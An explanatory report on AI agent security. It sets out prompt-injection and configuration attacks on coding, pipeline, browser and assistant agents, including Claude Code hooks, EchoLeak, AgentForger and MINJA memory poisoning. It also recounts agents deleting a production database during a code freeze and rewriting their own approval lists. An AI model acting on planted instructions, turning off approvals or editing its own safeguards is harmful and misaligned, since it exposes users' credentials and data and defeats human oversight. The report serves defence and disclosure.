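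The configuration was wrong because it limited whom the agent could pay and how much, but not what the payment was for. Each permission looked reasonable on its own, and no one had planted an instruction. Conventional software would have stopped at a case its rules didn't cover. OpenAI expects an employee to recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else, whereas an agent may infer that renewal is part of the job.

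When an agent makes a mistake, it can use its authority to cause harm without any attacker or attack channel. Filtering untrusted text can't help with these failures. Limiting the agent's authority helps against both attacks and mistakes, and the Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that measures against attackers may also prevent accidental harm.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify the risks

Two public classifications have become common reference points. MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, organised by tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). The version of October 2025 contained 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to the release notes in mbgsec's *Updates* (2025). That version also began to grade the evidence for each technique as "feasible" if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it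 has worked in a realistic exercise, or "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The agent security company Zenity worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents.

OWASP, a community organisation best known for its lists of web application weaknesses, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the list's ten categories, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. The table matches them approximately to the closest techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation, which used only part of ATLAS.

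| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Closest technique in the OpenClaw investigation |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hostile content redirects the agent | LLM Prompt Injection |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Exfiltration or Data Destruction via agent tools |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with leaked or excessive access | Credential harvesting |
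| ASI04 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other component is hostile | AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code it should not | Escape to Host |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text persists | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | False messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | An error spreads through automated systems | None |
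| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation wins approval for harm | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts against its owner's intentions | None |

OWASP and MITRE both list injection, hostile components, stolen credentials and poisoned memory. Both also have a separate entry for persistence, and MITRE has one for data destruction, so both schemes cover more than theft, the trifecta's narrow focus. MITRE also lists changes to an agent's configuration that disable its security features, which none of OWASP's ten titles covers. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE graded exfiltration through an agent's tools as realized, but data destruction only as demonstrated.

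OWASP's categories overlap because some describe a cause and others an outcome. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse (ASI02), but attackers also use poisoned inputs to hijack an agent's goal (ASI01). If an agent follows instructions in a hostile email and forwards private files, the attack fits ASI01 by cause and ASI02 by outcome. It may also fit ASI03 if the agent had more access than it needed.

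Some of OWASP's own examples are hard to classify. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list an attack on GitHub's MCP server under supply chain vulnerabilities, but in Willison's account the attacker didn't need to tamper with the server. Filing a public issue was enough to get the agent to copy private data into a pull request. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the Amazon Q incident under tool misuse, but the security vendor Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes it as the compromise of a coding assistant with more than 950,000 installations, which sounds more like a supply chain attack.

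ATLAS overlaps in a different way, because MITRE follows an attack from stage to stage and one weakness can appear at several of them. The OpenClaw investigation lists three separate techniques with the same description, in which web results, messages and skills inject instructions. Anyone who counts techniques to compare products may count the same weakness more than once.

ATLAS does not suit accidents well because its techniques describe what adversaries do. OWASP's categories can include accidents, but its example of a rogue agent is the Replit coding agent, which Cycode says deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. Classifying the event as tool misuse or excessive privilege instead of "rogue" behaviour would shift attention from what the agent did to why it was able to delete the database during a freeze.

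## How can settings files, instruction files and tool descriptions take over an agent?

A few files largely determine what an agent can do. Some list the commands it may run or the programs the harness should start, and others contain instructions for the model. Many are stored in the project the agent is working on, so anyone who can change the project can change them too. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit these.

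### Three flaws in Claude Code

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that let an attacker use a project's files against anyone who opened the project in Claude Code. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for the security vendor Check Point, and Anthropic fixed all three flaws before publication. The attacker had to get a settings file into a repository by contributing to it, taking over a contributor's account or publishing a useful-looking project of their own. The victim only had to download the project and start Claude Code in its folder.

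When Claude Code starts in an unfamiliar folder, it shows a trust dialog asking whether the user trusts the files there. The user would expect nothing in the folder to take effect until they answer.

Hooks are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points, such as after every file edit, without the model having to call them. Teams use them to format code or to block changes to sensitive directories. Hooks are part of `.claude/settings.json`, so a repository can supply them. Donenfeld and Vanunu wrote one that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, at the start of a session. The general trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so they expected a separate approval prompt like the one Claude Code showed for shell commands. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the folder, with no further prompt.

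The user had agreed to trust the folder without learning that this covered hook commands, and had no chance to refuse the command itself. Check Point reported the flaw on 21 July 2025, and Anthropic completed its fix, a clearer warning, on 26 August. According to the advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old dialog had not properly explained that accepting it let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Accepting the new dialog still had the same effect.

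An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and it often runs on the developer's own machine. A project can list its servers in a file named `.mcp.json`, with the command that starts each one. The improved dialog warned about these commands, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way to run one without any consent. They found two settings that approve a project's servers in advance, either all of them or only those on a list. With these settings, a new colleague who downloads the project gets the same tools without any setup. But a project could include these settings in its own settings file and so approve its own servers.

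With either setting in place, the command ran as soon as Claude Code started. The calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it, so refusing would not have stopped the command. Check Point reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September by making servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Tenable's *CVE-2025-59536* gives 1.0.111 as the first safe version.

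The third attack could steal a user's API key, the credential Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer, without running a command on the victim's machine. A project could change `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting that determines where Claude Code sends its requests for the model. Donenfeld and Vanunu first used it to route the traffic through their own monitoring program, and saw that Claude Code sent several requests containing the full API key before the user could answer the trust dialog. If the address had belonged to an attacker, starting Claude Code in the project's folder would have sent them the key.

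Here too, the damage happened before the user decided whether to accept the folder. Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and on 28 December Anthropic stopped Claude Code from sending any requests until the user had accepted the folder. Anthropic published the flaw as CVE-2026-21852 in January 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected.

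A stolen key could expose more people than an attack on one developer's machine. Anthropic lets teams keep files in shared workspaces, and every key for a workspace gives access to its files. The service blocked users from downloading uploaded files, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy. A thief could also delete the team's files, fill its storage or use up its credit.

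These attacks would have worked even if the model had ignored every planted instruction, because the harness itself ran the hook, started the server and chose the address based on settings in a file.

### What the trust dialog still allows

Similar flaws kept appearing. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-33068* (March 2026) describes how Claude Code applied a project's permission mode before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project that chose the mode without approval prompts could stop the dialog from appearing. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes another setting, which names a script for supplying the API key. Claude Code ran that script at startup, before the dialog. A harness has to read some settings to start, but any project setting it applies before the trust dialog can bypass that check.

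Amazon's coding assistant Q had a similar problem in its extension for the code editor VS Code. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, the extension automatically loaded MCP servers from a project's files, so a developer who opened a malicious repository could lose cloud credentials. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

Even when the dialog appears on time, it may give the user little information. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a 2026 report from a security vendor, examined Claude Code after Anthropic's fixes. A project could still approve its own MCP servers if the user accepted the folder. Pressing Enter once then started the server outside any sandbox with the user's full privileges, so the server could read login keys and the source code of unrelated projects before the model had done anything.

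Adversa also found that newer versions of the dialog omitted the warning about MCP. An earlier version had let users trust a folder while keeping its MCP servers off. From version 2.1, the dialog asked only whether the user had created or trusted the project, and mentioned that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Anthropic declined to treat the reported behavior as a vulnerability, because it regards accepting a folder as consent to the project's whole configuration. Adversa accepted that Anthropic could define consent this way, but objected that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to.

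Three competing products, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, also started a project's servers once the user trusted the folder. Of the four products, only Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. All four had "yes" selected by default.

The two accounts of the API key fix differ. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Anthropic delayed the traffic until the user accepted the folder, but according to Adversa's summary, Anthropic blocked the address setting in project files. If Anthropic only delayed the traffic, anyone who accepted a malicious folder would still send their key to the attacker.

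In automated runs, the agent may not wait for a person's approval. Anthropic notes in its documentation that Claude Code disables trust verification when it runs non-interactively, for example when a company uses it to check every proposed code change. Adversa tested such a job on its own GitHub repository. The job started a server from the branch under review, and the server sent out the job's environment variables, including a secret that Adversa had planted. Whoever sets up such a job therefore has to decide in advance whose branches it may process.

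### Instruction files and the people who review them

Claude Code enforces the permission rules itself, as Anthropic explains, so a hostile instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` can't give the agent new permissions. It can only get the agent to misuse the permissions it already has, which for a coding agent often include editing the project and running its tests.

An attacker still gains two advantages by using an instruction file instead of a support ticket. The harness loads the file at the start of a session, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to come across it. The model is also supposed to follow the file, so training it to distrust instructions in tool results gives less protection. For example, a line that tells the agent to run a script before testing looks the same whether the script is harmless or harmful.

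An attack can also combine settings and instructions. One of the settings Adversa examined lets a project approve particular tool calls in advance, so that the user sees no prompt. Unlike the server settings, it has no effect until the model makes one of those calls. A repository could include both that setting and an instruction file telling the model to make the call. The attack would then depend on the model's compliance, but the user would get no chance to refuse the call.

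Reviewers often miss these files. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that developers rarely check project configuration as closely as code because they think of it as metadata, not as something that runs. An attacker can add a settings file to a pull request that otherwise contains useful work. Adversa showed that an attacker can fit an entire script into the server list, so there may be no separate suspicious program to find.

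Instruction files are harder to judge than programs because they are written in ordinary prose. A reviewer can work out what a program will do by reading it, but testing an instruction once reveals little about how the model will treat it in the next session.

### Tool descriptions that change after approval

MCP servers bring in text from outside the project. When a harness connects to a server, it adds a description of each of the server's tools to the context so that the model can call them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that these descriptions affect an agent's behaviour by definition, because the agent needs them to use the tools. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore them.

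Whoever controls the server can put unrelated instructions in its tool descriptions, an attack known as tool poisoning. A description can affect the model even if the model never calls the tool. A sentence in the description of a weather tool could change how the agent handles email, since the model receives both tools' descriptions together. If the server runs on someone else's computer, the project may contain little more than its address, so a review of the project wouldn't reveal the descriptions.

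A user might approve a weather service whose tool descriptions are harmless. A month later, its operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's account, rewrites one of the descriptions. At the next connection, the harness passes the new text to the model, even though the user approved only the old text. An attacker can therefore attract many users with an honest tool before making it malicious.

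Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to web pages that load scripts from other companies' servers. Browsers limit what those scripts can reach, and Subresource Integrity lets a site's developer record a fingerprint of the script they approved. If the script changes, the fingerprint no longer matches and the browser blocks it. The researchers argue that agents lack comparable protection because it is hard to tell where an instruction came from, and ways of confining its effects are missing or unreliable.

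A harness could use the fingerprint idea, since comparing two texts doesn't require understanding them. It would record the tool descriptions the user approved and prompt the user for approval again if any changed. This would catch a description substituted later, but not one that was malicious from the start, or a server that kept its descriptions the same and began returning poisoned results.

Billieres, an independent researcher, found a related weakness in Claude Code. When a user approved a project server, Claude Code stored the server's name and later checked only that name. Someone who kept the name but replaced the command behind it could run a different program without Claude Code asking the user again. Billieres confirmed this in two versions from the 2.1 series and compared it to an earlier flaw in Cursor. The attack would have worked every time because the harness ran the changed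 command directly, whereas a changed tool description has to influence the model first.

### Skills as carriers

The publisher of a skill can use both text and code against the user. In the demonstration with a poisoned OpenClaw skill, which MITRE dates to January 2026, the researchers used a hidden prompt to get their code run. An attacker could have used that code to steal credentials.

The researchers shared the skill on ClawdHub, a public registry, where it received more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. MITRE links that figure to weaknesses in the registry's programming interface, which the researchers exploited to make the skill appear trustworthy. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people ran the skill, and it shows that users can learn little from a download count.

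MITRE notes that third-party skills in OpenClaw ran with the agent's full privileges and could write to its long-term memory without a sandbox, so the skill didn't need to break in. Installing one, even for a small task, gave its publisher access to everything the agent could reach. Removing the skill later would not necessarily remove what it had written to memory. An experiment with a single skill can't show how many malicious skills and tools are in circulation.

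### Agents that edit their own settings

An agent may be able to change its harness's settings even when outsiders cannot. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a report on research by Johann Rehberger, documents this in Amp, a coding agent built by the software company Sourcegraph. Amp kept its settings in the user's VS Code configuration, outside the project folder, where most coding agents cannot write. Amp could write there without asking permission, so the agent could change two lists that controlled its own behaviour.

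One list contained the shell commands that Amp could run without approval, so Amp could add a command to it and then run that command without asking the user. The other list contained MCP servers. When Amp added a server there, it immediately started the server by running whatever command the entry specified. Rehberger put an instruction in a comment in a source file and asked Amp about the file. Amp edited the server list, and the calculator opened.

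Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days of his report. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* dates the public disclosure to 5 August. Embrace The Red confirms the fix but doesn't explain how it worked. Christodorescu and colleagues classify the flaw as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that an attacker must not be able to alter the parts of a system that enforce its security. They recommend either preventing agents from changing such files or requiring a person to approve every change.

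Amp's design has changed since then. According to the current documentation in Amp's *Tools*, Amp doesn't ask for approval before running tools. The old permission rules are still available through a plugin, which Amp's *Permissions Reference* describes as support for legacy syntax. In the standard setup, an attacker no longer has any reason to edit the list of approved commands, because Amp would run the command anyway. The 2025 fix may still work, but it protects a safeguard that is no longer on by default. Amp advises people who often work with untrusted material to write their own policy plugin or use an isolated environment. Amp's *Security Reference* calls prompt injection a fundamental risk of tools like Amp and notes that reports of it don't usually qualify for a reward.

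Amazon's coding agent Kiro twice had a weakness that let it change its own settings. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* explains that in 2025 the agent could add entries to its own list of trusted commands. In July 2026, Intezer (2026) reported that Kiro could also rewrite the file listing its MCP servers without approval. Kiro reloaded that file whenever it changed and started the servers in it, so a single edit was enough to run an attacker's code with the user's privileges. Vaughan (2026), a software blogger, writes that the researchers hid their instruction to the agent on a web page, in tiny white text that a human visitor wouldn't notice.

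Amazon's 2026 patch required approval before the agent could write to the server list and several similar files. Vaughan says this treats the symptom, because the agent could still propose changes to the files that limit it. Kiro's documentation now describes a stricter rule that always blocks the agent from writing to its own settings folders, and users can't override it. The two flaws show that protection has to cover every file that can grant permissions or start programs, because closing off one list left the other available.

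An agent's instruction files need similar care. MITRE describes an attack on OpenClaw in which researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, started with instructions on a web page. The model called a tool that ran a script, and the script added the attacker's instructions to the text that OpenClaw would load in future. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server, and closing the page no longer ended the attack. Unlike the edits to Amp's and Kiro's settings, these instructions still worked only if the model followed them each time.

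### A link that built an agent

Attackers can also use this method to change settings that aren't stored in files. In July 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of the agent security company Zenity, published AgentForger, an attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents. Employees use this product to create agents that work with services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive. They describe the agent they want in a chat, and another agent, the builder, sets it up.

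The builder's web address could include an opening prompt. Zenity found that the page submitted this prompt automatically, though a user might have expected it only to fill in the text box. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a genuine chatgpt.com link and send it to an employee. The attack worked only if the employee was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service to ChatGPT.

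After one click, the builder carried out the whole setup:

1. It created an agent and attached the services that the victim had connected earlier, so no new consent screen appeared.
2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts with the new settings.

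Each time it ran, the agent checked the victim's inbox for emails from the attacker, followed the instructions in them and sent back the results. The attacker no longer needed the victim to click anything. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the agent in Zenity's demonstration found employees' pay data and a database password, and messaged colleagues under the victim's name to send them to a fake login page.

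This attack is an updated form of cross-site request forgery, in which a link or web page makes someone's logged-in browser send a request they never intended. The builder received the attacker's text as if it were the employee's own opening request. An instruction hierarchy would have ranked that text as a user's message, so training the model to distrust web pages and tool results would not have helped much.

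Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that criminals had used it. According to The Decoder, the fix removed the part of the web address that carried the prompt. That closes the route Zenity used, but it doesn't remove the second cause Zenity identified, which was that the builder could turn off approvals because a prompt told it to. If the builder still accepts such instructions, an attacker who finds another way to get text into it could turn off approvals again.

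### Who can write the settings

The cases suggest that anyone who can write a file that the harness follows has the agent's authority, and may have more. The servers in Claude Code, Amp and Kiro ran as ordinary programs with the user's privileges, so the limits on the agent's own tool calls didn't apply to them.

The rule is weaker for instruction files, tool descriptions and the text of skills, because whoever writes them can use the agent's authority only when the model follows them.

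To apply the rule, an owner has to consider more than the people with permission to edit the file. Anyone who could get a change accepted into the repository could change Claude Code's project settings. Kiro's server list belonged to the user, and outsiders had no direct access to it, but the agent could write to it without approval and also read web pages. A single successful injection could therefore let the author of any page the agent visited run programs on the user's machine.

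## How does an ordinary email, web page or pull request end in theft or damage?

An attacker who can't write to an agent's settings can still use its authority by getting text in front of the model. Harm then depends on four stages:

1. Entry: the attacker's content reaches the agent's context.
2. Adoption: the model takes up the attacker's goal as part of its task.
3. Action: the agent does something that its permissions allow.
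4. Outcome: the result leaves the system, or stays in it and affects later work.

An attack through text normally has to get through all four, so a defender can stop it at any of them. Developers' published success rates mostly measure adoption, but many of the failures below happened later, when the harness allowed an action and then handled the result unsafely.

### Two reasonable decisions that leaked secrets

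Software teams run automated jobs, together called a build pipeline, whenever someone reports a bug or proposes a change. On GitHub, where many teams keep their code, each job runs on a temporary machine called a runner. The runner often holds secrets, such as the API key for the team's paid model account and a token that allows changes to the repository. Many teams now include a coding agent in these jobs to sort bug reports or review changes.

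Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request on a public repository. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, opening one can be enough to start the agent. In that case, nobody at the company has to click on anything.

In 2026, Elad Meged, who builds agents for automated penetration testing at the security company Novee, attacked such pipelines in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he used the vendors' default settings or, for Google's Gemini CLI, the settings its documentation recommends for jobs that process untrusted input.

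Suppose a pull request contains a bug report with commands for reproducing the bug. The agent asks to run one of them. The harness checks whether the command could change anything, finds that it only reads, and approves it. The workflow then posts the output in the public thread for the maintainers to see. If the command read an API key from the runner, the attacker can now copy the key from the thread.

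Meged argues that neither decision is wrong on its own. A read-only command can't damage files, so approving it is sensible if the concern is damage. But the harness approves the command without checking who will see the output, and the publishing step runs no check of its own because the command has already been approved. Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and places the actual vulnerabilities in the harness.

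### Why each fix moved the boundary

Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, recounts that Meged broke Claude Code's GitHub workflow three times, each time after Anthropic had fixed the previous flaw. The first time, Claude Code put commands through 23 security checks. The checks treated one option of Git, the version-control program, as harmless text, but Git treated that text as the location of a program and ran that program. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that an attacker could then read any file on the runner and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials.

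In response, Anthropic removed the agent's access to Bash, the shell it used to run commands. Meged then got secrets out through read commands that the harness still approved automatically.

His last route went through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that Claude Code's web-fetching tool could open any address on that site without asking, even if the operator had restricted the agent's tools. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and the site counts their downloads. An attacker could publish a set of files, get the agent to download some of them in a pattern that encoded a secret, and work out the secret from the download counts. Ayush Paul's attack, in which Claude spelled out a name by following links, used a similar idea, but here the agent never contacted a server belonging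 to the attacker. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

Each fix closed the hole Meged had reported, and he doesn't consider the fixes careless. But each one also showed him what the harness now treated as safe, and so where to look next. There are many such holes because any action the harness approves may be unsafe when combined with a later step that uses the result. A harness with 20 kinds of approved action and five places where results can go has 100 combinations, and fixing one may leave the other 99 unchanged.

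He recommends that harnesses check trust again when a later step uses a result. For the public thread, the harness would have to check whether the output was fit to publish. For Hugging Face, it would have to check who controlled the particular file, since approving the whole site had allowed files from anyone who could publish there.

### What Google's advisory changed

Gemini CLI had one flaw in how it loaded settings and another in how it restricted what a misled model could do. Google described both in an April 2026 advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), and gave them the maximum severity score of 10.0.

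The settings flaw affected headless runs, where nobody is present to answer prompts. In these runs, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder and loaded configuration from it. If the job was reviewing a stranger's pull request, that folder could contain the stranger's settings, which could make the runner execute the stranger's code. Gemini CLI now loads such files only after the operator marks the folder as trusted.

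The other flaw involved the allowlist, the operator's list of permitted tools and commands. An operator could permit only `echo`, a command that prints text. But in a mode called "yolo", which skips approval prompts, Gemini CLI ignored that restriction and permitted every shell command. An attacker could therefore plant text that misled the model into running any command the attacker chose. Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI has enforced the list in this mode too.

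Google credits both Meged and Dan Lisichkin of the security vendor Pillar Security. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how the company's researchers started with a public issue and combined the unenforced allowlist with a leaked credentials file to gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project. An Editor can change most of what the project contains.

The advisory covers only headless runs, although Witts writes that Google redesigned the agent's "entire trust model". After the update, pipelines that relied on automatic trust stop loading their project settings. Operators can restore them by setting one variable, but Google tells those who process untrusted input to harden the workflow first. An operator in a hurry could set the variable and skip the hardening, which would bring back the danger from a stranger's settings. Pipelines fixed to an older version of Gemini CLI don't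 receive either change.

### A file that one run leaves for the next

Meged's attack on OpenAI's Codex carried an attacker's instructions from one run to the next. The workflow ran Codex twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. Text from an attacker could get the first run to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, which the second run then loaded as a trusted instruction file. Codex's sandbox protected a list of locations, but the first run could still write to `AGENTS.md`.

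OpenAI protected its repository by splitting its workflow into isolated jobs and documenting `AGENTS.md` as untrusted input. Underhill notes that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable, since each has to separate its own jobs.

Novee sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. But Meged attacked workflows that the vendors had built for themselves, and public records from Google and Anthropic confirm central parts of his account. His tests are better evidence about real configurations than Unit 42's attacks on an application that Unit 42 had built itself. They are weaker evidence about how often models follow planted text, because neither Help Net Security nor Witts gives a rate.

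### How other researchers got through each stage

RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found a different weakness in a similar pipeline, Claude Code's GitHub workflow. The workflow had two modes, and only one checked that the account triggering the agent belonged to a person. GMO Flatt Security explains that an attacker could use the other mode to bypass the restriction on who could start the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a single GitHub issue could let an attacker take over a vulnerable public repository. Anthropic's own repository for the workflow software was also exposed, so an attack could have spread malicious code to the projects that used it. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of the January report and added further protections that spring.

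A mistake in how the harness assembled the context helped Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University get an agent to adopt their instructions. Techzine reports that Claude Code Security Review, a tool for checking proposed changes, copied a pull request's title into the system prompt. This gave a stranger's text the highest rank in the instruction hierarchy, and a model trained to respect that hierarchy would have been more likely to obey it. The agent ran the requested commands and published two credentials as "findings" in a comment.

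Planted text can be a false bug report rather than an obvious command. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by IBM researchers on a proprietary assistant that diagnoses bugs on GitHub. When an issue reported an error that didn't match the code, the assistant often accepted the report as true. An attacker could invent an error and get the assistant to change its own copy of the code to fit. Those changes could then influence the fix it proposed to the owner. The assistant also posted detailed feedback after failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on a private project before trying a valuable one.

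A person had to tag each issue before IBM's assistant would work on it, and the development team treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant did afterwards. Approval is poor protection if the reviewer can't see the whole issue, and GitHub's formatting allows text that is hidden on the displayed page but remains in the raw version. The reviewer saw an ordinary bug report with some blank space, while the assistant received the hidden instructions.

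At the action stage, the assistant could run only commands on an allowlist, which the developers had built from the commands it used most in benchmark tests. Two of the permitted utilities, `sed` and `find`, have lesser-known features that start other programs. Eykholt and colleagues used these features to run their own code on the company's server, and could reach stored copies of other repositories from there. They ran the test in 2025 in an isolated copy of the service, using open-source models.

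Several harnesses tried to hide secrets from commands by removing the secrets from the environment, the set of variables that a program passes to any program it starts. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub workflow did this for shell commands but not for the tool that reads files, so the agent could still get the secrets through that tool. Witts reported that in Gemini CLI a command could recover the secrets from the program that started it. Guan found the same gap in GitHub's Copilot agent.

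GitHub had also given Copilot a scanner that looked for secrets in its output and a firewall that limited its network connections. Guan got four stolen credentials past the scanner by encoding them so that they no longer looked like credentials. The firewall didn't stop them because Copilot sent them out by saving changes to the repository, which it had to be able to do for its normal work. Checking output before publication, as Meged proposes, would therefore need to do more than search for familiar patterns.

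### EchoLeak and the link that nobody clicked

Owners who run an agent in a pipeline often choose to publish its output. Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, is an assistant that uses a worker's email and documents to answer questions, and it normally shows its answers only to that worker. But in June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which one email could make Copilot send private data to a stranger.

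Copilot searches the user's mail and files for material related to each question, so the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many subjects so that it would match many questions. The victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, but did have to ask Copilot something that brought up the email.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions in their email as if to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI system. Once Copilot had retrieved the email alongside the user's private material, it followed the instructions and included a web address in its answer that contained sensitive information from the context.

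A program displaying a page or message usually requests any image in it from the image's address without waiting for a click. In an ordinary email, the sender writes that address beforehand, so loading the image may reveal that somebody opened the message but can't reveal the contents of another file. Copilot, however, wrote the image address after reading the private data, so the request for the image could carry that data to the server.

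Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The browser also refused to load images from addresses that weren't on an approved list. That list included Microsoft's own services, and one of them, part of Teams, would fetch another address on request. When the browser contacted the Teams service, the service passed the request on to the attacker.

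The approved list failed for much the same reason as Claude Code's approval of Hugging Face. In both cases, the company listed sites it considered safe without establishing whether an outsider could use them to receive information. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before the disclosure and reported that no customers had been affected. The researchers demonstrated a complete attack chain in a widely used product but did not show how often it would succeed.

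### Browser agents and the user's logged-in sessions

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, so a shopping site open in one tab can't read the mail open in the next, even though the user is logged in to both. But an agent that operates the browser can see both tabs and act in them as the logged-in user. Text on the shopping page could therefore lead the agent to open the mail and copy something from it.

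A hostile request can come from another browser extension instead of a web page. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a July 2026 finding by Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's extension for operating the browser. The extension offered nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked on them. It didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension could fake one with six lines of code. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or Calendar.

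The attacker must first either get the victim to install a malicious extension or take over one the victim already uses. The victim must also be logged in to the services the agent will read. Manifold, a security vendor, rated the flaw high severity under default settings and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the agent then read the data silently.

The model adopts the task almost automatically here, because it is a genuine built-in task that appears to come from the user and contains no suspicious text. Zenity's AgentForger link likewise submitted an attacker's prompt as the employee's own. The fix for the fake click therefore belongs in the extension rather than the model. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, so an extension can check that mark and refuse to start a task without a real click. This check would not stop instructions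 planted in a website's text, since the user may really have asked the agent to read that site.

To steal a user's mail, an attacker needs the agent to read it and also needs some way to collect what the agent has read. A browser agent provides many ways to do this because it can fill in forms, open web addresses and post messages on any site where the user has an account. The same logged-in sessions could also let it delete files or change an account, even if nothing is stolen.

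### How memory carries an attack into later sessions

An agent with long-term memory may store a summary of a hostile page as a fact or a preference. When the harness adds that summary to the context of a later task, the summary may look like the agent's own notes. The model can't tell that the text came from a stranger unless the harness has recorded the source, which OpenClaw failed to do.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack, called MINJA, on agents that learn from stored examples of earlier work. The agents kept one memory for all their users, and the attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask questions. In one version, the agent answered questions about health records. The attacker asked about one patient and added a false explanation that sent the agent to a different patient's data. The attacker then repeated the question with less and less of the explanation,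 until the agent stored an innocent-looking question with the wrong reasoning. When another user later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved this example and copied the mistake.

The researchers got malicious records into memory in more than 95% of attempts, and the later attack succeeded about 70% of the time. The second rate is lower because, after the agent saves a record, a later question must still retrieve it and the model must follow it.

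These rates probably overstate the danger to an agent that has been in use for a while. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the attack on health-record agents and found it much less effective when the memory already contained legitimate records, which could take the malicious example's place in the context. The attack also relies on users sharing a memory, so the rates don't directly apply to a personal assistant that saves notes from web pages.

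A personal assistant may face fewer malicious records, but each can stay in its memory for a long time. An attacker who gets text into that memory once can influence every later session that retrieves it, whereas without memory they would need to get new text past the model in every session. The owner may also struggle to find the stored text, because a search for the attacker's wording will miss it if the agent has summarised it in its own words.

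## What happens when an agent's own access is set up wrongly?

An attacker who reaches an agent's control interface, the page or port through which the owner gives it orders, doesn't have to get the model to follow planted text. The harness passes on the attacker's messages as the owner's, so even a model that ignores every planted instruction will carry them out.

An exposed database lets a stranger read its records and perhaps change or delete them, but an exposed agent also lets them use every account connected to it. Someone who controls an agent can ask it for the owner's mail, and the request reaches the mail service from the usual machine with the usual credentials, whereas a thief who finds a mail password in a database still has to log in, possibly from an unfamiliar place that triggers a security check. SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, warns in *How Exposed OpenClaw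 Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that such abuse can blend into normal activity for this reason.

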